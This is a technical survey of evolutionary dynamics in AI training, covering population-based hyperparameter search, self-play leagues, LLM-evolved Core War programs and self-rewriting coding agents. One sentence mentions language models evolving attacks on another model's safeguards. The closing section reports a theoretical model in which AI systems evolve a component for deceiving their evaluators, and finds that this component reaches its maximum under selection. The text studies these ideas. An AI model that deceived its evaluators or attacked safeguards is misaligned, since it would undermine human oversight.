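A bell curve with mean m and variance 0.01 is proportional to e^(−50(h − m)²), and selection multiplies it by e^(−200h²). The product is another bell curve, centred at m/5. Starting at 0.1, the exact mean moves to 0.02 and then 0.004, while the linear formula predicts −0.3 and then 0.9.

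The formula fails because it assumes the slope at the mean is the same across the whole population. The population has a standard deviation of 0.1, but the weighting e^(−200h²) is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the slope changes considerably within the population.

Weaker selection makes the formula more accurate, even though it lets more variation accumulate. The table gives the variance at which the population settles when every network is replaced in each round, and the factor by which one round then multiplies the distance to the optimum:

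| Selection strength | Settled variance | Exact factor | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.055 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.17 | −3.8 |

If networks copy each other at random times instead of all at once, the linear formula no longer predicts a reversal. At a selection strength of 100 and a variance of 0.01, it predicts the right direction but five times the true speed.

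The correction is simple for a bell-shaped population. One round moves the mean by exactly V times the slope of the logarithm of the population average of e^(kΦ). Evolution strategies follow a similar averaged slope.

The published simulations of this problem do not test how the mean hyperparameter moves, because Borghi and colleagues drew the starting values evenly from −1 to 1, which put their mean close to the optimum at 0. The population did contract around 0, but some spread remained because mutation never stopped. With 100 networks, median fitness jumped at each round of copying, then declined because training moved the weights towards the newly mutated hyperparameters.

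### Four equal optima and a balancing pole

A second test used Himmelblau's function, a standard surface with four equally good optima. Borghi and colleagues started 100,000 networks with weights in a small square around the origin. Training moved the networks to nearby optima, and copying moved some from one optimum to another, until the population gathered around the one at (3, 2).

With so many networks, chance alone would take far too long to eliminate three equally fit groups. But the four optima are equal only when the hyperparameter that shifts the training target is exactly zero, and every copy mutates it. If its value is h, the formulas of Borghi and colleagues imply that training ends at a point where fitness is lower by about 4h² times the squared distance of the optimum from the origin. This squared distance is 13 for (3, 2) and between 16 and 25 for the others. With a selection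 strength of 100 and σ = 0.1, a group at (3, 2) should grow about 12% faster per round than one at the next best optimum. (This is a rough calculation that ignores training noise.)

The optimum at (3, 2) therefore has an advantage much like survival of the flattest, because its descendants lose the least from mutation. It also had a head start, because training from the origin leads into the quadrant where it is the only optimum. The experiment is consistent with the rule that a fixed landscape maintains one type, but it does not show what happens when several types are truly equal.

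The fast-training assumption fails when there is little noise, because a network then stays at the first optimum it reaches and its copies inherit that location through their weights. More training between rounds would not move the copies away from that optimum in any practical amount of time.

The third test was CartPole, in which a network pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Borghi and colleagues trained 500 small networks while evolving three hyperparameters: the learning rate, the batch size and the rate at which random exploration declines. The top 20% replaced the bottom 20% after every 300, 500 or 1,000 training steps. Fitness was the average reward over a network's most recent episodes. Averaging over more episodes gave steadier evaluations and faster progress. After 30 rounds, the best hyperparameters lay in one small region.

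Borghi and colleagues interpret the benefit of averaging as evidence that selection works better when it can act on effective fitness. But averaging also reduces random scoring error, which would help whether or not their theory is right. Their measure is a plain average of rewards, whereas effective fitness averages e^F and so favours settings with more variable results. Their proofs also don't cover selection by rank, although they expect a similar reduction to hold.

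### Why these populations do not split

Such a population is large enough to branch at a fitness minimum, so its size doesn't explain why it stays together. With the quadratic problem's values of N = 100, μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, it would pass Wakano and Iwasa's threshold for deterministic branching at a minimum with a curvature w₂ of only 0.0026. At a selection strength of 100, an upward curvature of 0.000026 in Φ would be enough.

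The formula assumes that fitness varies only slightly across the population, so it is less reliable under strong selection. If Φ curved upwards as sharply as it curves downwards in the quadratic problem, w₂ would be 400. The weights e^(200h²) would then grow faster than the tails of the bell curve shrink, and the formula's term for disruptive selection would no longer make sense. At moderate curvatures, though, the population is so far above the threshold that its size is unlikely to be the obstacle.

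The obstacle is the fixed landscape of Φ, on which two settings can never each invade the other.

Actual runs offer little direct evidence about splitting. Jaderberg and colleagues traced the ancestry of two populations and found that all the final networks in each descended from a single initial network, although several sub-populations survived for a long time. This does not rule out a split, because two lasting branches would also share an ancestor.

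In one of Xu and colleagues' puzzle runs, two reinforcement-learning objectives remained in use until the end. One reuses each batch of answers for several updates, and the other uses it only once. Mutation alone could explain why both persisted, because each mutation had a 20% chance of switching the objective, and the run's 204 mutations would be expected to produce about 40 switches among eight learners.

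Selection might also have helped to maintain both objectives. When a learner copied another's weights, it kept about half of its own hyperparameters, so a learner with a cautious objective could build on weights found by a learner with a bolder one. Its success would then depend on which other learners were present, and the fitness landscape would no longer be fixed. To test this, a developer could stop mutating the objective partway through a run and check whether each objective can spread from a single learner when all the others use the other objective.

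## Self-play and leagues, where fitness depends on the opponents

In self-play, a model trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its success depends on which other variants are present. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) credits self-play with advances in backgammon, Go, chess and the strategy game StarCraft II. A league is a population of agents that play matches against each other and train on the results.

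Selection is frequency-dependent only if the opponents change too. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that treating the other agents as part of the environment is correct while they are frozen but not once they are all learning. So if a breeder scores every variant against the same frozen opponents, the test is fixed and no lasting split is possible.

Most leagues play zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. Let f(y, x) be the average payoff of agent y against agent x, for example its chance of winning minus one half. If agents leave copies in proportion to their payoffs, f(y, x) is also the invasion fitness of a rare mutant y, because the mutant meets almost nobody but residents. In a zero-sum game

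f(y, x) = −f(x, y)

A fixed test, with f(y, x) = S(y) − S(x), also satisfies this equation. It is a special case in which a single rating for each agent predicts every result. Other zero-sum games contain cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, and no such rating can describe them.

### When the average trait follows the canonical form

*Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) describes self-play as a form of adaptive dynamics. A single agent stands for the whole population, and training moves it along the selection gradient. If many variants coexist, their average may follow a different path, but it follows the canonical form exactly if the payoff is quadratic in the traits and the traits follow a bell curve.

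With one trait, a quadratic zero-sum payoff has the form

f(y, x) = s · (y − x) + ½ · a · (y² − x²)

and the selection gradient is g(x) = s + a · x. Suppose that each variant grows at a rate equal to its average payoff against the current population. By the Price equation, the mean trait m then changes at a rate equal to the covariance between trait and growth. For a bell curve with variance V, the covariance of y with itself is V and its covariance with y² is 2mV. Therefore

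dm/dt = V · (s + a · m) = V · g(m)

With several traits, V becomes the covariance matrix of the population.

The variance also changes, at the rate aV², which is the selection term in Wakano and Iwasa's equation. If a is negative, selection reduces the variance and the mean moves more slowly. With a = −1 and a starting variance of 0.01, the mean covers half the distance to the singular point in 100 units of time and nine tenths of it in 900. With constant variance, it would take only 69 and 230 units. Mutation can replace the lost variance. Cebra and Strang (2024), in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, add unbiased mutation to the model, and the equation for the mean stays the same.

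Cebra and Strang also simulated 20,000 agents with two traits. The mean moved almost exactly in the predicted direction, but the covariances would have matched the predictions closely only in a larger population. The researchers made mutation strong enough to balance selection, because otherwise the population would first have collapsed into competing clusters, which a single bell curve cannot describe.

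The formula can fail even for a quadratic payoff if the distribution is lopsided. Suppose the payoff is ½(x² − y²), so that 0 is the best trait value, and 90% of agents have trait −0.1 while 10% have trait 0.9. The mean is 0, where the gradient is zero, so the formula predicts no movement. But the few agents at 0.9 do much worse than the rest, so the mean falls at a rate of 0.036. Non-quadratic payoffs also cause errors, because they distort a bell curve as selection proceeds.

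Lechon-Alonso and colleagues remove both restrictions by describing each agent with pairs of new coordinates, chosen so that the payoff is a sum of terms of the form y₁x₂ − y₂x₁, one for each pair. They call the game with a single term the disc game. If finitely many coordinates are enough, as they are for any finite game such as poker, the mean in these coordinates obeys an adaptive-dynamics equation exactly, whatever the starting distribution. The matrix in this equation is again the standing covariance. For 800 strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one pair of coordinates accounted for 90% of the variation in performance.

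This result is difficult to use for forecasting because the breeder needs to know the payoffs to find the coordinates and has to track a covariance matrix that changes as selection proceeds. The result also covers only selection among existing variants, since the underlying model has no mutation.

### Why zero-sum games have no branching points

In a zero-sum game with one trait, no singular point meets the conditions for branching. Differentiating f(y, x) = −f(x, y) once in x and once in y shows that the mixed derivative f_xy equals its own negative wherever y = x, so it is zero there. Every convergence-stable point is therefore a local fitness peak. The same is true on a fixed test, where f_xy is also zero.

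This argument relies on second derivatives, which can all be zero. *Continuously stable strategies as evolutionary branching points* (2010) shows that in such cases a population can split even at a point that nearby mutants cannot invade. But a split still requires two types that can invade each other. As on a fixed test, f(y, x) = −f(x, y) rules this out, for any number of traits and any rule that gives more copies to agents with higher payoffs. (The conclusion follows from antisymmetry and is not a published result, although Cebra and Strang note that the mixed derivative vanishes with one trait.)

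When a zero-sum league has only two types, x and y, selection does not depend on their frequencies. If y makes up a share p of the population, its average payoff is (1 − p) · f(y, x), and the average payoff of x is −p · f(y, x). The difference is f(y, x) for every p, so the better type keeps the same advantage from its first copy until it has taken over. Selection in a zero-sum league can depend on frequencies only when there are at least three types.

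### What changes with several traits

With two or more traits, a point can be convergence stable even though mutants can invade it. In an invented example, let the payoff be

f(y, x) = ½(y₁² − x₁²) − 1.5(y₂² − x₂²) + 2(y₁x₂ − y₂x₁)

The selection gradient is x₁ + 2x₂ in the first trait and −2x₁ − 3x₂ in the second. Both eigenvalues of the coefficient matrix are −1, so small deviations from (0, 0) shrink to zero if mutation is equally strong in both traits and uncorrelated. Yet when residents are at (0, 0), a mutant at (y₁, 0) has fitness ½y₁², which is positive for any nonzero y₁.

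The population still does not split. If a mutant at (h, 0) invades, it takes over completely because the old residents cannot return. Selection then raises the first trait to about 1.2h and lowers the second. The lower second trait makes a high first trait a disadvantage, so the population returns to (0, 0).

Whether it returns depends on the supply of variation. If steps in the first trait have more than three times the variance of steps in the second, the point repels the population. Selection on standing variation alone can produce this imbalance. If both traits start with a variance of 0.01 and there is no mutation, selection widens the spread in the first trait and narrows it in the second, and the ratio of the two variances passes three after about 33 units of time. Cebra and Strang prove that without mutation the variance in a case like this becomes infinite in a finite time, here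 after 100 units. Before then, a real population would reach the limits of its traits, or the quadratic formula would stop applying.

Several types can last in the spread-out population, but only if they form a cycle. Without a cycle, one type would beat all the others and replace them. In the same game, consider agents A at (0, 1), B at (−1, −½) and C at (1, −½). A beats B by 0.375, B beats C by 2 and C beats A by 3.625. All three have the same average payoff when they make up 33%, 60% and 6% of the population respectively. Multiplying all the traits by the same small number leaves the cycle and these shares unchanged, so such a cycle exists arbitrarily close to the singular point.

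Geritz, Metz and Rueffler (2015) study mutual invasion outside zero-sum games in *Mutual invadability near evolutionarily singular strategies for multivariate traits*. They find that a population with three or more traits may branch in a way that it cannot sustain near the singular point, though this cannot happen with one or two traits.

### Self-play can go in circles

The disc game shows that self-play can go in cycles, so a steady record of wins against the latest opponent is no evidence of progress. If the resident is at (1, 0), a mutant's payoff is −y₂, so selection lowers the second trait. The direction of selection turns as the resident moves, and the agent travels clockwise around a circle. Every version beats the one just before it, yet after a full turn the agent is back where it started. A version from three quarters of a turn ago would beat the current one.

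A common remedy is to train against all past versions instead of only the latest, which is called fictitious self-play. In the disc game, this slows the circling but doesn't stop it. According to formulas from Lechon-Alonso and colleagues, ordinary self-play circles about 16 times in 100 units of time, while fictitious self-play circles a little over twice and spirals outwards.

Populations also cycle. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues show that if some mix of all the types gives each of them the same payoff, the population keeps returning close to its starting composition. No continuous measure of the population can then rise steadily, so selection is not optimising anything. If no such mix exists, some types die out. The coexistence of A, B and C is precarious because nothing pulls the population back to the balanced shares after a disturbance. With separate generations, the swings grow over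 time. In a small league, chance would probably eliminate one of the three, after which only one type would survive.

### Why leagues of similar agents look like ladders

Few leagues look like rock-paper-scissors, possibly because their agents are similar. Cebra and Strang prove that as a population gathers more tightly around a point where the selection gradient is not zero, the chance that it contains any cycle falls to zero. A smooth payoff is almost linear over short distances, so differences in rating decide nearly every match. The size of the cyclic part relative to the ranked part falls with the square of the population's spread when there are several traits, and with the fourth power when there is one. Cycles can persist however similar the agents become only at a singular point, where the gradient is zero, and only if there are at least two traits.

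In the simulations, agents evolved one trait, the probability of choosing a given move in a simple game. The payoff was the chance that one type would replace another in a small simulated contest, minus one half, which makes any game zero-sum. The cyclic part fell to zero in the prisoner's dilemma and to about 1% in the stag hunt, where hunters must cooperate to catch the larger animal. In chicken, where each player hopes the other will swerve, it grew at first and then fell to about 10%. In another set of runs, with four traits and randomly generated payoffs, it fell from 100% to 6%.

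Some runs of chicken ended with several clusters of agents, and Cebra and Strang excluded those runs from their convergence analysis. Two types cannot protect each other under this scoring, so the clusters were probably temporary, evenly matched or part of a larger cycle.

The theorem assumes smooth payoffs and similar agents, so a consistent ranking among versions from one training run does not rule out cycles in the game. Researchers have trained Go programs that beat superhuman systems but lose to human amateurs, who in turn lose to the superhuman systems. Ordinary self-play among similar systems had not revealed this cycle, and most players regard Go as a game with a clear order of strength. A developer looking for cycles should test agents that differ widely from the current population.

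### Programs that fight in a shared memory

Kumar and colleagues studied self-play in Core War, a game from 1984. Programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer, typically 8,000 cells, and each tries to make the others crash. A warrior can overwrite its rivals' instructions or its own. The team used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write warriors and then rewrite them.

Their method starts with one warrior and evolves a second to beat it. Each later round evolves a new champion to fight all the earlier ones, which stay unchanged. Within a round, an algorithm called MAP-Elites sorts warriors into a grid by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they use. It keeps only the best warrior in each cell, so a new variant competes only with the warrior already in its cell.

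The team first ran a single round against each of 294 warriors written by humans. Selection against a single opponent produced specialists. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3% of the human-written warriors, but each one alone beat or tied with only 27.9% on average.

Further rounds made the warriors more general. Kumar and colleagues ran the full method from 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 human-designed warriors not used in training. On average, champions from later rounds beat or tied with a larger share of these warriors, and one of the best beat 80% of them. Generality rose even when each champion trained only against its immediate predecessor, so a changing opponent was enough to increase it.

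Training against more past champions reduced cycles (sets of three champions in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A). Extending the training history from one round to ten cut the number of these cycles by 77%.

Champions from separate runs also came to perform more similarly against each human-designed opponent, although their code stayed as varied as before. The convergence was weak and visible only across many runs. Complete convergence would take an exponentially growing number of rounds, according to the fitted curves. Behaviour also changed more slowly as each run went on. Kumar and colleagues partly expected this slowdown, because each new champion makes up a smaller share of the opponents and so changes the fitness landscape less.

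The convergence between runs is more informative. Adaptive dynamics would predict it if most starting points led to the same attracting point. But all the runs used the same language model, and a bias in its rewrites could have pushed them in the same direction. Such a bias would probably have made the code more alike too, which did not happen.

The canonical equation fits this system poorly because it assumes evolution proceeds in small steps, and even a small change to a warrior's code can completely alter the outcome of a battle. Fitness may still have a usable slope on a coarser scale. Kumar and colleagues converted each warrior's code into a list of numbers with a text-embedding model, and a linear formula based on those numbers explained 46% of the variation in generality. But generality is scored against a fixed set of opponents, and a developer would need the slope of fitness against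 the current opponents to predict the next champion.

### Who maintains the diversity?

The designers imposed much of the diversity in these experiments. A warrior can keep its place in the MAP-Elites grid even if it would lose to every warrior in the other cells. The program also stores old champions and keeps using them as opponents. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single cell, each round produced weaker warriors than it did with the full grid, especially later in the run. Diversity therefore helped the search, but the comparison cannot show whether selection would have preserved it, because a single cell holds only one warrior at a time.

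AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system from 2019, is an earlier example. Its main agents trained against the whole league, including frozen copies of past agents. The designers added exploiters, agents whose only task was to find weaknesses in the main agents or the whole league, and periodically reset them to a starting point learned from human games. Exploiters did not have to beat the rest of the league to stay in it, so the variety of opponents is not evidence of branching.

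Newer systems combine language models with similar methods. Kumar and colleagues describe two. In one, language models write strategies for a pursuit game and for attacking another model's safeguards. The other produces checkers players with an established method that adds one new strategy at a time, trained against a calculated mixture of the existing ones. The proportions of that mixture come from the designers' algorithm, not from how many copies each strategy would leave.

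To test whether selection maintains the diversity, the developer would have to remove this protection by unfreezing the old agents, dropping the grid, and letting every agent leave copies according to its results. Selection is maintaining a type if that type can recover after being reduced to a few copies among the others. In a zero-sum league of two types, at least one must fail this test unless they are exactly evenly matched. With three types, all may pass if they form a cycle.

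### Games that allow a split

The public-goods game of Wakano and Iwasa has a branching point because both players can gain from the same investment. *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game* (2015) gives the general condition for games of this kind. If b₂ and c₂ are the coefficients of the squared terms in the benefit and the cost, an intermediate singular point can be a branching point only if

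2b₂ < c₂ < b₂

When the benefit rises more slowly as investment grows, b₂ is negative, so c₂ must be negative too. Wakano and Iwasa use b₂ = −1.4 and c₂ = −1.6, which meets the condition. The mixed derivative f_xy is then −2.8, whereas it would be zero in a zero-sum game.

A change in scoring can remove the branching point. Suppose that a breeder runs the same game but scores each player by its payoff minus its partner's. The shared benefit cancels, and only the difference in costs remains:

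f(y, x) = −4.56(y − x) + 1.6(y² − x²)

The gradient is now −4.56 + 3.2x, which is negative for every investment between 0 and 1, so the population evolves towards investing nothing instead of splitting into contributors and free-riders. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues make a similar point about the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where scoring players by the difference in their payoffs removes the shared reward for cooperation. When a developer trains agents to negotiate or collaborate, the choice between scoring them by total earnings or by wins therefore affects whether they can split into lasting types.

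A population can still split when the total payoff is fixed, if more than two players compete at once. Suppose three players compete for one prize, which goes to the player who differs from the other two. A rare type nearly always wins, so two types can each invade the other. A smooth version of this game can have a true branching point if the reward for being different outweighs the loss from moving away from the best trait value. (This is a calculation from the branching conditions, not a published result.) In the Core War experiments, survivors share a fixed total of points, but a new warrior may fight many champions in the same battle. The argument against branching therefore applies to the warriors' one-on-one battles, but may not apply to the battles in which they evolved.

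Separate populations of attackers and defenders are another exception. Suppose attack 1 works only against defence 1, and attack 2 only against defence 2. When defence 1 is common, attack 1 spreads. That favours defence 2, which favours attack 2 and then defence 1 again. Both attacks can persist because each depends on a different defence, even though every match is zero-sum. Breeding attackers against a single frozen defender would leave only the attack that works best against that defender.

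## Programs and agents rewritten by language models

Language models rewrite many kinds of program besides Core War warriors, and most of these programs compete on a fixed test instead of fighting each other. The best-known system is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe it, AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs that all try to solve the same problem, and repeats this loop:

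1. It selects some of the better programs as parents.
2. It passes them to a language model, which writes changed versions.
3. An evaluator, which the user usually provides, runs the new versions and scores them.
4. The best working versions enter the database and may become parents themselves.

Earlier systems of this kind needed thousands of attempts to find a good program, according to *ShinkaEvolve* (2025). Its system chooses parent programs more carefully, rejects proposals that are not novel enough and learns which of several language models to use. It found a better solution to a circle-packing problem than AlphaEvolve did.

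The same loop can evolve agents. A coding agent is a program that gives a language model instructions and tools for editing software, so it can also edit its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one such agent. In each round it picks parents from an archive, has each parent write a modified version of itself, and tests the result on programming tasks. It is named after computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 proposal for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial, but it relies on tests instead of proofs. According to *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), the archive accepts every child that compiles and can still edit code, even if its score is low. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that the language model itself never changes.

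Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, compared this system with their own successor to it and with SICA, an agent that edits its entire codebase. All three started from the same agent and had a budget of 800 evaluations, each of which is one attempt at one task:

| | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% |
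| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% |

SWE-bench Verified contains real faults in published software, and Polyglot contains programming exercises in several languages. The ranking on SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence, because the top two systems differ by only two tasks and SICA kept running into errors after 360 evaluations. The gains over the starting agent are more convincing. In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the system had not trained on, the evolved agent solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent.

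These archives are small. The Huxley-Gödel Machine adds an agent whenever the number of evaluations, raised to the power 0.6, exceeds the number of agents. This gives about 55 agents after 800 evaluations and 220 after 8,000.

### How far a rewrite moves a program

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collected 121 runs of four systems, including ShinkaEvolve, on 16 problems in mathematics and competitive programming. Each run lasted 100 iterations, and the runs together produced 10,672 programs. A language model sorted the edits into nine overlapping types.

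The most common type of edit changed only numerical constants, but 1,075 of about 10,500 edits replaced a core algorithm with a different one. On one geometry problem, changing a single constant raised the score by 0.015, while deleting a whole phase of the program and retuning several constants raised it by 0.067. The odds of raising the score were 1.55 times as high for edits that replaced an algorithm as for other edits. The ratio was 3.58 for edits that added or removed an external library, but agreement between the language model and a human reviewer was poor for this type alone.

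Most rewrites are rejected or do not lead to the final best program. One of the four systems, GEPA, explicitly rejects proposals, and it accepted only 429 of 2,137. In a typical run of about 100 programs, the line of descent from the starting program to the final best one was only four steps long on the programming problems and six on the mathematical ones.

Random mutation rarely produces a good new algorithm, and in biology a large mutation is usually harmful. Language models draw on what they learned in training, so for them some large steps are more promising than small ones. But when Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, ran one evolutionary loop with 15 older models on eight tasks, producing 72,000 candidate solutions, the models that moved further from the parent on average finished with worse results. The relation disappeared once the team accounted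 for how often a child beat its parents, so large moves seem to have been harmful only because they failed more often. This study compared models, whereas Pelleriti and colleagues compared types of edit, and a weak model may move far because it fails to preserve what already works.

The team also had a second model write some of the offspring. It was about as good as the first at solving the task in one attempt but worse at improving existing solutions. As it wrote more of the offspring, results fell sharply in route planning and bin packing, and less consistently when the task was to improve prompts.

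Whether a step counts as small depends on the shape of the fitness landscape. In *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mapped landscapes for six tasks, using populations of 20 and up to 2,000 evaluations per run. They found many local peaks, especially in problems such as route planning. In the search for a formula for bacterial growth, 98% of candidates were far from the best, which the team attributes to the large effect of even minor changes to a formula or its constants. Programs have no natural measure of distance, so the team treated two as neighbours if the language model had produced one from the other. A different model would therefore create a different landscape from the same programs and scores.

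A slope is more likely to be meaningful when only a program's constants change. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned only their constants with a standard optimiser, using 24 evaluations each. This improved 22 of the programs. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best program its run eventually produced. Much of the late progress in these runs could therefore have come from tuning a few constants. If the score responds smoothly to the constants, a forecaster might use an equation of the canonical form for them and treat each new algorithm as a jump.

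### Where rewriting leads without selection

A language model is also biased toward certain kinds of programs. To isolate this bias, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, asked a model to change a small program that controlled an agent on a grid, then to change the result, and so on for 300 steps. They accepted every valid change, so there was no selection. They recorded both the full code and its skeleton, meaning the structure without details such as directions and actions.

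They ran 150 such chains, using 50 differently worded prompts and three starting programs. The median chain visited about ten skeletons. Chains in which random code replaced random parts of the program visited about 143, so the programming language allowed far more variety than the model produced. Some chains ended up alternating between two programs.

The wording of the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. Asking for "exploratory modifications" led to an average of 140 skeletons, compared with 1.7 for "a small mutation". Results also varied by model, with Claude Sonnet 4 producing as few as six different programs in 300 steps and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning producing up to 301, counting the starting program. The team ran each combination of model and prompt only once, so the ranking of models is uncertain.

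A language model's preference for certain trait values can stop a trait from evolving even where selection still favours change. Suppose selection raises a trait by 0.2 per generation and rewriting then moves every copy 10% of the way back towards 0. The trait settles at 1.8, because 0.9 × (1.8 + 0.2) = 1.8. The bias acts on the whole population because every child is a rewrite, so it can have an effect that rare biased mutation could not.

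These chains also make the Core War experiments harder to interpret. The runs in those experiments converged in behaviour while their code stayed varied, which made a bias in the rewriting model seem an unlikely cause. But Gurkan and colleagues suggest that selection may sometimes hide convergence in the code. Their programs were written in a tiny language, however, and they did not test how the programs behaved.

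Language models' edits lack the symmetry that theorists usually assume for DNA, where a mutation and its reverse are about equally likely. A model that readily replaces a slow search with a formula may almost never do the opposite. Yet lineages do return to old code. Pelleriti and colleagues found that in the median run, about 30% of added lines matched lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier, typically five iterations before. This share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs, perhaps partly because the stock of deleted lines also grows.

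### A trait that moves against its gradient

When a proposer mixes small and large steps, a trait can evolve in the opposite direction to its selection gradient. Let the trait be the length of a program in hundreds of lines. Suppose that 95% of rewrites add ten lines, a step of +0.1, and the breeder keeps one in ten of these. The other 5% switch to a much shorter algorithm, a step of −3, and the breeder always keeps them. The mean change per rewrite is

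0.95 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 × (−3) = 0.0095 − 0.15 = −0.1405

Near the resident, fitness increases with length. If a step of +0.1 succeeds with probability 0.1, the slope is 1, and the version of the canonical equation for biased mutation gives a change of +0.0095 per rewrite. This equation assumes that every step against the gradient fails, so the jumps to a shorter algorithm contribute nothing to its prediction. The true mean change is about 15 times as large and is toward shorter programs.

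Someone who watched only a few rewrites could easily miss this, because about two thirds of the accepted rewrites make the program longer, and there is a 60% chance that ten rewrites in a row include no jump. The calculation also applies to only one resident, because a jump changes the program and may change both the rewrites the model proposes and their chances of success.

The invasion test still works here because it compares each variant with the resident directly. Let M(z) be the share of rewrites with step z, and P(z) the chance that the breeder keeps such a rewrite. The expected change is then

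sum of z · M(z) · P(z) over all steps z

This is the average of one step of the jump process that Champagnat described for rare mutations. A breeder cannot list every program that a language model might write, but can ask for 200 rewrites of the current program and test each one. In the example, the sample would almost certainly include some jumps. If only one rewrite in 1,000 were a jump, the sample would have an 82% chance of containing none, although a single jump might determine the course of the run.

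Sampling can predict traits better than it can predict code. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs that had set a new best score in their runs and submitted the prompt behind each one ten more times. The new programs nearly always worked, and their code almost never matched the original's, but they reached a median of 76% of the original's score. Some shortfall is expected, since a record score usually owes something to luck.

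The Darwin Gödel Machine never removes a working agent from its archive, so the test needs a further change. The breeder would have to measure whether a type's share of new parents grows, instead of waiting for the old type to disappear.

### When the proposer evolves

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine write their own successors, unlike the programs tested in AlphaEvolve, so a change to an agent can affect both its score and the quality of its children. Some parts of the system stay fixed, including the rules that choose parents and maintain the archive. *Hyperagents* (2026) notes that the procedure for deciding what to change was also fixed and written by hand, and presents a later version in which agents can edit that procedure too.

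The canonical equation can handle a distribution of mutational steps that depends on the resident, because it can use a new variance after each replacement. It is harder to account for selection on how well agents design mutants. When mutation is rare, an agent that designs better mutants gains little from them at first, because nearly all its offspring are copies. When every child is a new design, an agent's success depends almost entirely on what it designs, and its own score may be a poor predictor of how fast its line will grow.

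Harris has developed a theory for this situation. It replaces the trait axis with an infinite tree in which each program is a node and its possible successors are branches. The probability that program m designs program n is Q(n, m). The fitness f(m) is the amount of computing power that people allocate to the descendants of m. If y(m) is the amount of program m in one generation, the amount of program n in the next is

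sum of Q(n, m) · f(m) · y(m) over all programs m

People control f in this model, but the programs themselves determine Q. Evolution moves only outwards along the tree, so a program never reappears.

A program's long-term success depends on its lineage exponent. Start with one unit of the program and let Z(s) be the total amount of its descendants after s generations. The exponent is the limit of Z(s) to the power 1/s as s grows, which is the average factor by which the lineage grows per generation. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A has 3 units of descendants and B has 1. After three generations they have 3 and 4, and after ten they have 3 and 512. A's exponent is 1 because its lineage stops growing after the first generation, and B's is 2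 because its lineage doubles in every generation after the first.

A descendant can never have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's lineage includes everything the descendant will produce. If all the exponents exist, any branch whose exponent falls below that of the original program eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population. Evolution then looks like a gradual weeding out of these branches, some of which may have high current scores, while some low-scoring branches may last.

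### When fitness rises, and when it does not

Fitness need not increase in this model. If each program designs a single successor that is half as fit as itself, fitness falls towards zero. Selection cannot prevent this because there are no alternatives to select. In biology, most offspring closely resemble their parents, so a good type does not vanish just because it produces some bad mutants.

Harris first considers a weak safeguard, in which every program has a probability of at least η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. The long-run growth factor is then at least η · f*, where f* is the upper limit of fitness the tree can reach. With η = 0.1 and f* = 2, this guarantees a factor of only 0.2. Mean fitness may also keep oscillating.

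The stronger condition, called η-locking, is that every program has a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only copies itself. If fitness is bounded, the population's mean fitness then converges to f*. With η = 0.1 and f* = 2 again, locked copies with a fitness above 1.9 start lines that multiply by more than 1.9 per generation. The rest of the population grows more slowly. Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9. Fitter unlocked programs lose at least a tenth of their offspring to the locked lines, so each adds at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 offspring to the rest. The same argument works for any threshold close enough to f*.

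The value f* is the highest fitness that designs descended from the starting program can approach, and it may be far below that of the best possible program. Nearly all running programs also eventually become locked copies, which design nothing new. The theorem fails if fitness has no bound, because a program may then be so fit that its children far outnumber all earlier locked copies, and a share of nearly 1 − η of those children are useless.

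An archive offers some of the same protection with fewer resources, because it can store one copy of a good program and reuse it as a parent later. The best score in the archive then never falls. But this does not guarantee that the average score rises or that the search ever gets close to f*.

Harris leaves out communication between AI systems, strategic interaction and the merging of code from different lineages. Each program has a fixed fitness, so the model has no branching points. The assumption that programs never reappear conflicts with the chains of Gurkan and colleagues, but this is easy to repair. If the same code reached by two routes counts as two nodes, the tree has no loops and the theorems still apply. (This extension is not part of Harris's paper.)

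### Capability and deception

Harris also applies the theory to AI systems that mislead the people who evaluate them. Each program has a capability component and a deception component, and its fitness is the sum of their contributions. The components evolve independently, so a deceptive system is no more or less likely than an honest one to design a capable successor. With η-locking and bounded fitness, both contributions converge to their maximum, because total fitness can reach its maximum only if both do, and independence ensures that evolution can reach designs that combine the two.

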